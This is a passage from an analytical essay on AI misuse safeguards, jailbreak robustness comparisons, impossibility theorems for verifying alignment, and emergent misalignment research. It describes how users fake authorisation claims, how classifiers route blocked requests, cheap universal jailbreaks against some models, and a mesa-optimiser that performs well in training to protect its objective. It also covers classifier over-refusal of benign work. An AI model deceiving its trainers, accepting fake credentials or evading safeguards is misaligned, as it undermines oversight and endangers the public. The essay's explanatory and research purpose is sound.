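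However, intelligence cannot make up for missing facts. A human copywriter who saw only the request for an email would be no more able than the model to recognize it as phishing, but one who also had to build the web page would soon notice that it collected passwords. Agents now carry out longer tasks like this, and an agent that makes both the email and the page has the context that the chatbot in the 2024 example lacked. The phishing argument still applies to users who ask only for the email, but they account for a smaller share of what people do with AI systems than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it.

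Users can also supply false context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that existing safeguards infer who the user is, and why they are asking, from text the user has written. Anthropic reports that its newest model is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Nobody can mislead a processor in this way, because its operation does not depend on anyone's purpose. A model is more selective than a processor because it can take purposes into account, but dishonest users can exploit that ability.

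Wybitul proposes to get the context from a source that is harder to fake. Developers would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and train a classifier to recognise answers in those categories. Before delivering such an answer, the system would check the user's credentials, for example whether a recognised research institution has confirmed that the user works there. A verified vaccine researcher could then get an answer about how antibodies recognise a virus, while an anonymous user could not. In the earlier calculation, the credential is further information that separates two groups whose texts are the same. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and wrongly blocked answers, and leaves open exactly how to verify people and where to set the boundaries of the categories.

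Companies can also watch accounts over time, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than building safety into a model. An analyst can examine hundreds of requests together, so that small differences between phishers and honest users add up, and may be able to work back from a real attack. Suppose again that 1 user in 100 is a phisher, and that an account makes 100 independent requests, each of a kind that phishers make 1.1 times as often as honest users. The odds that the account belongs to a phisher rise from 1 to 99 to about 139 to 1. If phishers and honest users made exactly the same requests equally often, the odds would stay at 1 to 99 however many requests the analyst examined, and the company would need other evidence, such as a victim's report.

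Monitoring mostly catches misuse after it has happened. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) includes the thesis that "Detection is more important than prevention". This is plausible for phishing, since the company can close the account and the police may find its owner, but less plausible for a biological attack. Wiener's condition from 1960 also applies, because correction after the fact helps only if the harm is slow or reversible enough.

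### One model under two names

Developers in 2026 combine filters, credentials and monitoring to prevent misuse. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a class of models called Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model and had let only a handful of organisations use it. The successor to Claude Fable 5 came out on 1 September under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for anyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The two have identical weights, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different safeguards.

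According to the system card, the safeguards against cyberattacks start with a small detector that picks out conversations related to cybersecurity by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* reports Anthropic's figure that at least 95% of sessions with the June version never used the older model.

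Safeguards greatly limit what the public can do with the same weights. In a test with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of Firefox whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. Anthropic reports no separate cyber results for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers intervened consistently in all such tests and left it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

The filter cannot detect intentions either, so Anthropic sorts requests by the kind of work involved. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, because people who have it are more often the software's defenders. It may not look for them in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those. It also hands over requests for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems with permission. Anthropic admits that its classifiers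 will continue to block some benign uses as a precaution. This is the over-refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, though the company limits the effect by offering a weaker model to everyone and fewer restrictions to users it has vetted.

Anthropic gives different users different levels of access. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme that relaxes the cyber safeguards on some of its other models, and Anthropic says the programme will soon include Mythos-class models. A parallel programme for life scientists, set up with the US government, has enrolled its first participants. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. For everyone else, Anthropic says the new cyber safeguards interrupt users of its programming tool about 60% less often per session than the old ones. It also says the new biology safeguards trigger on harmless elementary and medical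 questions 85% less often than the original ones. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they compare its safeguards only with earlier ones that were stricter or less accurate.

This case gives both sides of the argument some support. If "model" means the weights, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because the same weights are suitable for the public with one set of safeguards and not with another. If it means the service a company sells, a good deal of safety comes with the product, more than a reader of their essay would expect. Doctorow's description of the appliance also fits, because Fable is Mythos with additional software that stops some uses. The difference is that this software runs on the developer's machines, not the user's.

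### How well the safeguards hold

In July, the non-profit FAR.AI (2026) published an independent comparison of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It tested the models with several hundred thousand prompts designed to get past their safeguards. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

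| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested; $24 for cybersecurity alone |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 240-fold. FAR.AI stresses that the results do not certify any model as secure. The headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that adversaries could easily evade model alignment is no longer true as a general statement. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has also changed his mind. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted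 that effective defences against misuse were possible.

The comparison does not weaken the phishing argument, because FAR.AI tested requests that a safeguard ought to recognise as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor had described jailbreaks as potentially fixable, and their argument was about misuse that requires no jailbreak. Two well-protected models also do not protect the public if others of similar ability are easy to break. As FAR.AI points out, someone whom one model refuses will probably try another. The least protected of the capable models therefore determines much of the marginal risk of all the others.

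Central hosting also lets governments have a model switched off, a power they never had over programs on people's PCs. In June 2026 the US government had Fable and Mythos switched off over a reported failure of their safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had given it only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak that other public models shared. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said that the company had refused to fix the jailbreak. Transformer's article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* opposes the shutdown and objects that there was no published threshold, technical finding or independent review by which anyone could judge it.

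Doctorow's warning that control ends in surveillance has proved partly right. A company has to examine many conversations to recognise misuse across them, and business customers have objected to Anthropic's keeping their data. In response, Anthropic plans to introduce a system, in phases from this autumn, that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic says the customer will also carry out any human review by default. This should work well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but less well if the bank itself is misusing the model.

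## What can be proved about programs and about trained models

Misuse would be less of a worry if developers could prove before release that a system will never do a certain thing, whoever uses it. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this for programs, and several recent papers derive similar results for AI systems. These theorems seem to set the same limit in both cases and could be cited as evidence that the two alignment problems are one, but each depends on assumptions, some of which do not hold for the models that companies release.

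### Rice's theorem

Every program computes a function, meaning that for each input it either gives an output or runs forever. A property of such functions is non-trivial if at least one computable function has it and at least one does not. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the function it computes has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI by defining an alignment property as a set of functions that count as safe.

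The property has to concern what a program computes, not how it is written. Some programs are longer than 100 lines and some are not, but anyone can tell which by counting the lines.

The same reasoning applies to what a program does while it runs. Suppose a program must not delete the user's files, and someone claims to have a checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program will ever delete the files.

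1. Take any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T ever halts on I.
2. Write a new program W. It runs T on I in a simulation, where nothing T does can affect the real files, and afterwards deletes the user's files.
3. If T halts on I, W reaches its last step and deletes the files. If T runs forever, W never gets that far.
4. Give W to the checker without running it. "Yes" means that T halts on I, and "no" means that it does not.

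The checker would therefore reveal, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this. If one existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program halts when given its own text. D would then loop forever if the program halts, and halt if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so neither the procedure nor a perfect checker can exist.

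An imperfect checker is still possible. Anyone can run a program, and if it deletes the files, they know for certain that it is harmful. A more cautious checker approves only the programs it can show to be harmless, so it never approves a harmful program but rejects some harmless ones. Compilers for many languages work this way when they reject programs that might mix up numbers and text.

### When an access right can leak

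Computer security researchers found the same limit half a century ago. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled a computer's protection as a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user, and each column for an object, such as a file. The cells list rights, such as the right to read or write. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or removing rights or by creating or deleting subjects and objects. A system is "safe" with respect to a right, in the narrow sense used here, if no sequence of commands can give that right to a subject that should not acquire it.

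Harrison and colleagues proved, "under surprisingly weak assumptions", that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. The table can grow without limit, so a set of commands can use it as memory to run any program and leak the right only if that program halts.

An algorithm does exist if each command performs only one basic operation. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* explain why. A command that creates a subject cannot also give it a right, so all new subjects are alike and it is enough to consider adding one. That leaves a limited number of possibilities to check. The original paper also claimed that this restricted problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman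 Revisited*.

The restriction is severe, because on most computers a user who creates a file becomes its owner in the same step. But according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described another system in the same year for which an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the system's size. In their model, subjects can only take rights from others, grant their own, create new objects and remove rights. Designers who want to know whether a system is safe can therefore choose rules that allow an algorithm to determine this.

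### Results about AI systems

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting argument to AI. A superintelligent machine runs a program R, which takes the state of the world, D, as input and can act on the world. The machine is containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. This requires a procedure that decides whether R will do harm when given D. The proof that no such procedure exists is the one above, with harming humans in place of deleting files. It assumes that R can simulate any program, that D can include any program for R to simulate, and that the machine's language contains an explicit operation that harms humans.

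The title claims more than the proof establishes. Alfonseca and colleagues count a control strategy as a failure if it ever stops a harmless run. A strategy that stopped the machine whenever it could not rule out harm would still protect people, though it might block most of the machine's useful work. The theorem also applies to ordinary computers. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones with justified confidence. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They may be right, but that depends on what a superintelligence would be like, which is outside the scope of computability theory.

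A neural network of fixed size is easier to check than a program in one respect. It performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. Checking every input may still take far too long. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A typical question is whether the output stays below some limit for all inputs in a given range. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, as Großmann reports, that even simple questions like this are NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. The network is a linear formula, and easy to check, for any one pattern of active units (those with positive input) and inactive ones, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

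Agarwal (2026) brings these results together in *No Certificate for Alignment*. A verification procedure should never certify a misaligned system (soundness), never reject an aligned one (completeness), and finish in time that grows at most polynomially with the system's size (tractability). Agarwal argues that no procedure can do all three, though any two are possible together. The argument assumes a class of models that includes ReLU networks large enough to express any computable function on bounded inputs. The conclusion that alignment is undecidable also requires transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that can simulate any program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models do not strictly qualify, because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the maximum length of text they can take in). Only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

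The paper's separate argument about testing assumes that, for any finite set of test inputs, there are an aligned and a misaligned system that behave identically on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a classifier receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so no test outside that interval can distinguish them.

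This is correct for tests, but Agarwal presents it as a limit on every fast verifier. A verifier that could read θ would need no tests, because it could compare 0.04 with 0.05. The argument therefore applies to an outside auditor who can only send a model inputs, not to a developer who has the weights. But nobody knows how to read an answer from the developer's billions of weights as easily as from one threshold.

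Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, certified this for a box covering 49% of the region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. The experiment shows how imprecise this method is, but checking this network exactly would be easy. Its 32 units divide the plane of possible inputs with at most 32 straight lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. The number of pieces becomes unmanageable only with more inputs and layers.

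Transformers are even harder to analyze in theory. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind in which each position in a text attends to exactly one other position. They treated the transformer as a device that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and asked how hard it is to decide whether it accepts at least one string. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions every algorithm that solves it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. It is this hard because a small transformer of this kind can count to very large numbers. For any number n, there is one whose size is only polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted string has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 4 billion for n = 5. The result also holds with fixed-precision arithmetic, provided the order of the calculations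 is fixed.

If n were much larger, such a string would not fit in any deployed model's context window. Limiting the length of the input makes the question easier in principle, but there are still far too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 fragments. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that verification tools have made substantial progress on simpler networks but that transformers remain "largely out of reach". They suggest looking for transformers that cannot implement large counters and may be easier to verify, much as Jones, Lipton and Snyder chose more manageable rules for access rights.

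*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a result showing that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not remove the worst-case difficulty of verifying it. This makes it less likely that only contrived networks are hard to verify. But a network with random noise is not the same as a trained one, so trained networks could still be easier to verify.

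### Programs written to be proved

These theorems all concern methods that must work for every system in a class, and they do not prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, very small programs that run for a long time before they halt. The record for programs with five working states was 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 others that people believed would run forever and could not prove would do so. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled these cases with a computer-checked proof that confirmed the record, though the general problem remains undecidable.

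Engineers have also proved properties of useful software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with memory and the processor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave according to a formal specification. The proof rules out crashes and several common kinds of security flaw, including buffer overflows. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces its access rules.

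The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program directly. The proof of correctness doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, because the specification doesn't describe how long operations take.

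Klein's team could prove this partly because they wrote the kernel with a proof in mind. They avoided features of C that are hard to reason about and allowed interrupts only at a few chosen points. They could also change the code when a proof failed.

De Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI developers do something similar. Since nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, they want developers to build systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and to guarantee that every system halts. The halting requirement removes the obstacle in Rice's theorem, because the program W in the proof above might run forever and so would no longer be allowed.

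Ensuring that a language model halts is easy, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text and the program around it can limit the number of fragments. But a program can do harm before it halts, so the proposal depends mainly on the aligned operations. Operations that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read files and send emails can leak a confidential file by emailing it.

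### Why a trained network resists the same approach

To prove something about a large program, someone states a fact for each part that holds before and after that part runs, for example that no two programs own the same piece of memory. The programmers usually know these facts because they relied on them when writing the code. Training sets a language model's weights without anyone relying on such facts. The weights may contain regularities that a proof could use, but researchers have to discover them first, and training isn't designed to make them simple.

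Tools can verify small networks without such insight by searching through the patterns of active units. Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They could check, for instance, whether a network would ever give a particular kind of advice when another aircraft was far away and much slower. The question was easy to write down because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed.

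Nobody can yet write down a similar question for "does not harm". As with the phishing emails, whether an output does harm can depend on things the text does not mention. The impossibility theorems assume that this difficulty has already been solved. Alfonseca and colleagues include a ready-made operation that harms humans, and Agarwal assumes a mathematically defined alignment score. Even if verification were instantaneous, developers would still need a specification, and someone would have to validate it.

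*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to fill this gap by combining a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that derives a quantitative guarantee from the two. Großmann points out that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model. Smith made the same objection to proofs about missile-warning software, so this problem is not new to AI. But a specification for a general AI assistant would have to describe much of what people do with it, whereas the seL4 specification has to describe little more than the computer.

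Conventional software often lacks a full specification too. Nobody has proved a web browser correct or is likely to soon. But engineers can choose the part that matters most for security, keep it small, and prove that part correct. Developers cannot yet do this with a language model, because they cannot isolate the part that determines whether it follows an instruction and rewrite that part in 8,700 lines of code.

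### Statistical guarantees

People who cannot define good behaviour in one formula may still be able to list many of its requirements. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) bases a theory on this, called Aligned-PAC learning. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard theory of how well results on a sample carry over to unseen examples.

In Aligned-PAC learning, a requirement, or "proxy", has three parts: a loss function ℓ that scores behaviour, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers in ordinary traffic, and another how often it collides in dangerous situations. There is also a distribution T over requirements. The aim is to find a system *h* that minimises the probability of violating a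 requirement drawn from T:

P₍ℓ, D, τ₎ ∼ T [ E*ₓ* ∼ D ℓ(*h*, *x*) > τ ]

E is the average over situations *x* drawn from D. Meeting a requirement by a wide margin counts no more than barely meeting it, so a car cannot make up for collisions by imitating humans more closely on empty roads.

The most useful guarantee concerns testing a finished system. Testers draw new requirements at random from T, try the system on new examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and the testers use 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. A system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of the requirements in T then has at most a 5% chance of passing. Each draw has more than a 1% chance of picking one of these badly violated requirements, and when it does, the average loss on the 35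 examples exceeds the threshold at least half the time. The chance of passing all 600 is therefore at most about 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5%. To lower the tolerated share of badly violated requirements from 1% to one in a million with the same 5% limit, the testers would need about 6 million requirements.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a way to estimate how much worse a system does on all of T than on the requirements used to train it. Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as many tests, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For training, they propose repeatedly giving more weight to the requirements that a model still violates, then choosing at random among the resulting models. On average, this mixture meets every training requirement if a single model could meet them all by some margin and each round of training comes close enough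 to the best possible result.

They leave open when a system that meets its training requirements will also meet new ones. Testing can reveal whether a particular system does, but only if the testers fixed that system in advance. Developers who change a model in response to the results need new requirements to test it again. How to choose T is also an open problem. In the CoinRun experiment, testers would have caught the agent that ran past the coin only if T had included levels with the coin away from the wall. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it tests.

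The guarantee also applies to averages over randomly drawn situations, so a system may satisfy it and still fail badly on a rare input. This matters most when an attacker is looking for such an input.

The testing guarantee doesn't depend on how the system was built, so it applies equally to neural networks and conventional programs. It can supplement a proof about a conventional program, but for a large language model it is about the strongest guarantee currently available.

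## Whether a language model is a computer, an agent or both

Several of the theorems about AI systems assume a transformer that can simulate any program. Such a model would be a general-purpose computer, and a computer has no goals. People who regard AI alignment as a new problem instead describe a trained model as something that has goals of its own or may acquire them. The description matters because a computer with no goals can only execute its instructions correctly or incorrectly, whereas an agent's goals can conflict with those of the people it works for.

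### Prompts as programs

One chatbot can translate a letter, mark an essay and draft a contract, and its user changes only the text of the request, or prompt. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) therefore compares the prompt to a program and the model to the environment that runs it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that for one specially constructed model the comparison is exact. They describe a transformer of fixed size for which every computable function φ has a finite prompt π such that, for every valid input *x*:

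answer(π followed by *x*) = φ(*x*)

The same transformer is used for all functions. Each function has its own prompt, which stays the same for all inputs, however long. Similarly, a laptop runs different programs on the same hardware.

The proof uses a tiny programming language for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. Flipping one digit takes five instructions:

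0. If the digit is 1, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 1.
2. Halt.
3. Write 0.
4. Halt.

The prompt lists the instructions. The transformer then writes a record of each step, called a chain of thought, from which it can compute what is on the tapes at any moment. It needs this record because a transformer that answers immediately cannot even compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

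The theorem idealises real models in several ways:

- Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand, without any training.
- Each part of the transformer attends only to the best-matching positions in the text, whereas real models spread their attention over many positions.
- All arithmetic is exact, and the number of digits it needs grows slowly with the length of the computation.
- The model always produces the most likely next fragment, with no random choice.
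- The chain of thought can be as long as necessary, so there is no context window to run out of.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, removed the second idealisation by proving a similar result for the kind of attention that real models use. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) gives a single prompt that makes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal machine. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same for Meta's Llama 4 with 1,857 rules. At each step, the model receives the prompt and two symbols from the front of a string, and produces one or two symbols, which a simple program adds to the end of the string.

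A printed table of 1,857 entries could replace the model, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The power to run any program comes mostly from the loop and the unlimited string. Lewandowski and colleagues got the result even from networks with random weights, after training separate networks to translate the symbols in and out. They conclude that training makes a model programmable, so that people can get what they want by asking in ordinary language, but does not give it its computing power.

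The result fails without the loop. Schuurmans (2023) pointed out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model that reads texts of limited length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. One reason is that its numerical labels for positions in the text eventually repeat. They also proved that an agent made of such transformers, a memory and some simple tools can simulate any program. A processor without memory is limited in the same way, so a model corresponds to a computer only when combined with its surrounding program.

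### What the comparison leaves out

Unlike a program, a prompt leaves most of the steps to the model. *Promptware Engineering* notes that this makes control indirect, and that people adjust the wording by trial and error. Tang, Liu and Böhme (2025) add in *Empirical Computation* that a model's outputs are samples from a probability distribution, so an answer can be right one time and wrong the next.

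If a prompt is a program, a chatbot also differs from a bare computer in having behavioural tendencies before its user programs it. Given only "hello", it replies politely in a recognisable style, and it will refuse certain requests that follow.

### The model and its characters

The essay *Simulators*, published in 2022 under the pseudonym janus, popularized a view that explains these habits without attributing goals to the model. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, has to continue a lawyer's letter as a lawyer would and a swindler's letter as a swindler would. According to the essay, the model is a simulator that produces characters but is none of them, much as the laws of physics produce storms and birds without being either. Further training makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear nearly every time.

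The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues illustrated the difference in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot's character claims to have done the same, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Nothing in the conversation has settled which object it is.

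On this view, "alignment" could refer to three things. Aligning the model would mean improving its predictions, and by that standard a model that writes a convincing swindler is doing its job well. Aligning the character would mean keeping the assistant honest and considerate, and preventing another character from replacing it during a conversation. Aligning the deployed system would include the filters and permissions around the model, which are how Anthropic can sell the same weights under two names. The second sense doesn't apply to ordinary software such as a word processor, which behaves the same whether the user is writing a sermon or a blackmail letter.

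The simulators view suits base models best. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems and completing tasks, whether or not any human would have written the same text. This training can favour whatever gets results, so it is less obvious that the resulting model is still imitating someone.

### Dullien's objection to talk of goals

Thomas Dullien, whose theory of weird machines explains how exploits work, thinks people should not speak of a model's goals or values. In his blog post *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), he describes a language model as a function that turns a sequence of words into probabilities for the next word. He treats a text as a path through a space with many dimensions, which the model extends one random step at a time. The model stops when nobody "cranks the shaft" to generate another word. Dullien finds it as strange to attribute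 ethics or a will to survive to this function as to a weather simulation.

He proposes a replacement for the usual vocabulary. Alignment would mean putting a limit on the probability that the model generates an undesirable sequence. Let *B* be the set of undesirable texts and *x* the prompt. Then:

P(*B* | *x*) = Σ p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · p(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) …

The sum runs over every text *y* in *B*, and each factor is the probability of the next word. The probability of a single text is easy to calculate. If its three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the model will generate it 1% of the time. But *B* contains far too many texts to add up their probabilities, and Dullien concedes that nobody can define *B* except by giving examples.

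Developers can estimate the sum by sampling, but as with other statistical guarantees, the estimate holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Dullien points out that for any unwanted text that fits in the context window, someone can choose the context that makes that text most likely.

His proposal has the advantage that a claim about probabilities can be checked, while a claim about a model's "values" may mean several things. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. It supports his objection to loose language, arguing that the assumptions behind these terms, such as the assumption that a model has to reason in natural language, may hold research back.

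The usual reply is that almost anything could be called "just a function". A brain obeys physical laws, so in principle a function could describe it too. Dullien anticipates this reply and answers that human thought is far more complex and less understood, and that he could not begin to estimate the probability of a person's next sentence. In an online discussion of his post, a reader objected that everyone can do this roughly, since people are much more likely to complain about lack of sleep than to say a string of random words.

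Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, gives a more practical reply in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*. He agrees that a base model merely predicts text. But further training narrows its output to the kind of text that one human personality might produce, and the result is consistent over thousands of conversations. Saying that OpenAI's GPT-4o is more obsequious than its o3 model describes a real difference, and it conveys as much as the longer statement that GPT-4o more often produces texts a human would find obsequious.

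Dullien's definition also works poorly for agents because, as with phishing emails, the harm depends on more than the text. The command "delete this folder" may be routine or disastrous. The set *B* would therefore have to include facts about the world as well as texts. People who talk about an agent's goals are often trying to describe many such situations at once, for instance by saying that the agent tends to remove obstacles to finishing a task.

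### When it is useful to speak of goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that can be applied without settling what a machine is like inside. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. People who take the physical stance use the laws of physics. Those who take the design stance rely on knowing what the thing is built to do, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. Those who take the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

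Dennett thinks that describing a system as having goals is justified when it allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible or much harder to make. An opponent cannot follow a chess program's millions of calculations, but can assume that it wants to win and reliably predict that it will take an undefended queen. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help in this way, because anyone can already predict that it will stay there.

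Alignment researchers often mean something more demanding. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search, so it is not an optimiser. Training is one, since it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a network that was also an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Its objective might differ from the one the developers used in training.

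"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that matches what people want, from inner alignment, which means getting the learned objective to match the training objective. The paper's most worrying case is a model that understands it is in training and performs well so that nobody changes its objective. Programmers have no reason to expect this from a conventional program, because a compiler doesn't produce a second, hidden objective from correct source code.

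A system can pass Dennett's test without being an optimiser in this sense. The CoinRun agent, for instance, may only have had a habit of moving right. When the usual route is blocked, an agent acting from habit carries on or stops, while one that searches finds another way round. Experiments on language models have mostly measured behaviour, so they bear more directly on Dennett's question than on Hubinger's.

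### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of responding to coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class, even though the code was the same.

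A programmer would not expect this of ordinary software. If someone changes the tax calculation in a till's software, the greeting on the receipt should stay the same. When an unrelated function does break, the cause is usually code or data that the two parts share, and the programmer can find it. In a neural network, all the answers depend on largely the same weights, so side effects from narrow training are unsurprising, but it was surprising that they had a common theme.

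Other researchers have repeated the finding with other training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained on narrow data about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the effect varies from question to question, and that the original model's internal activations on a question help predict how misaligned the retrained model's answer will be.

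Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, several of the relevant features correspond to misaligned characters, and one "toxic persona" feature has a particularly strong effect. Amplifying this feature makes a model more misaligned, and suppressing it makes the model less so. A little further training on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment.

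Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four models with public weights. Amplifying a single feature made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a public collection of training text for passages linked to those features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the simulators view well. Training on bad code seems to make a villainous character more likely, and that character was already available because people have written so much about villains.

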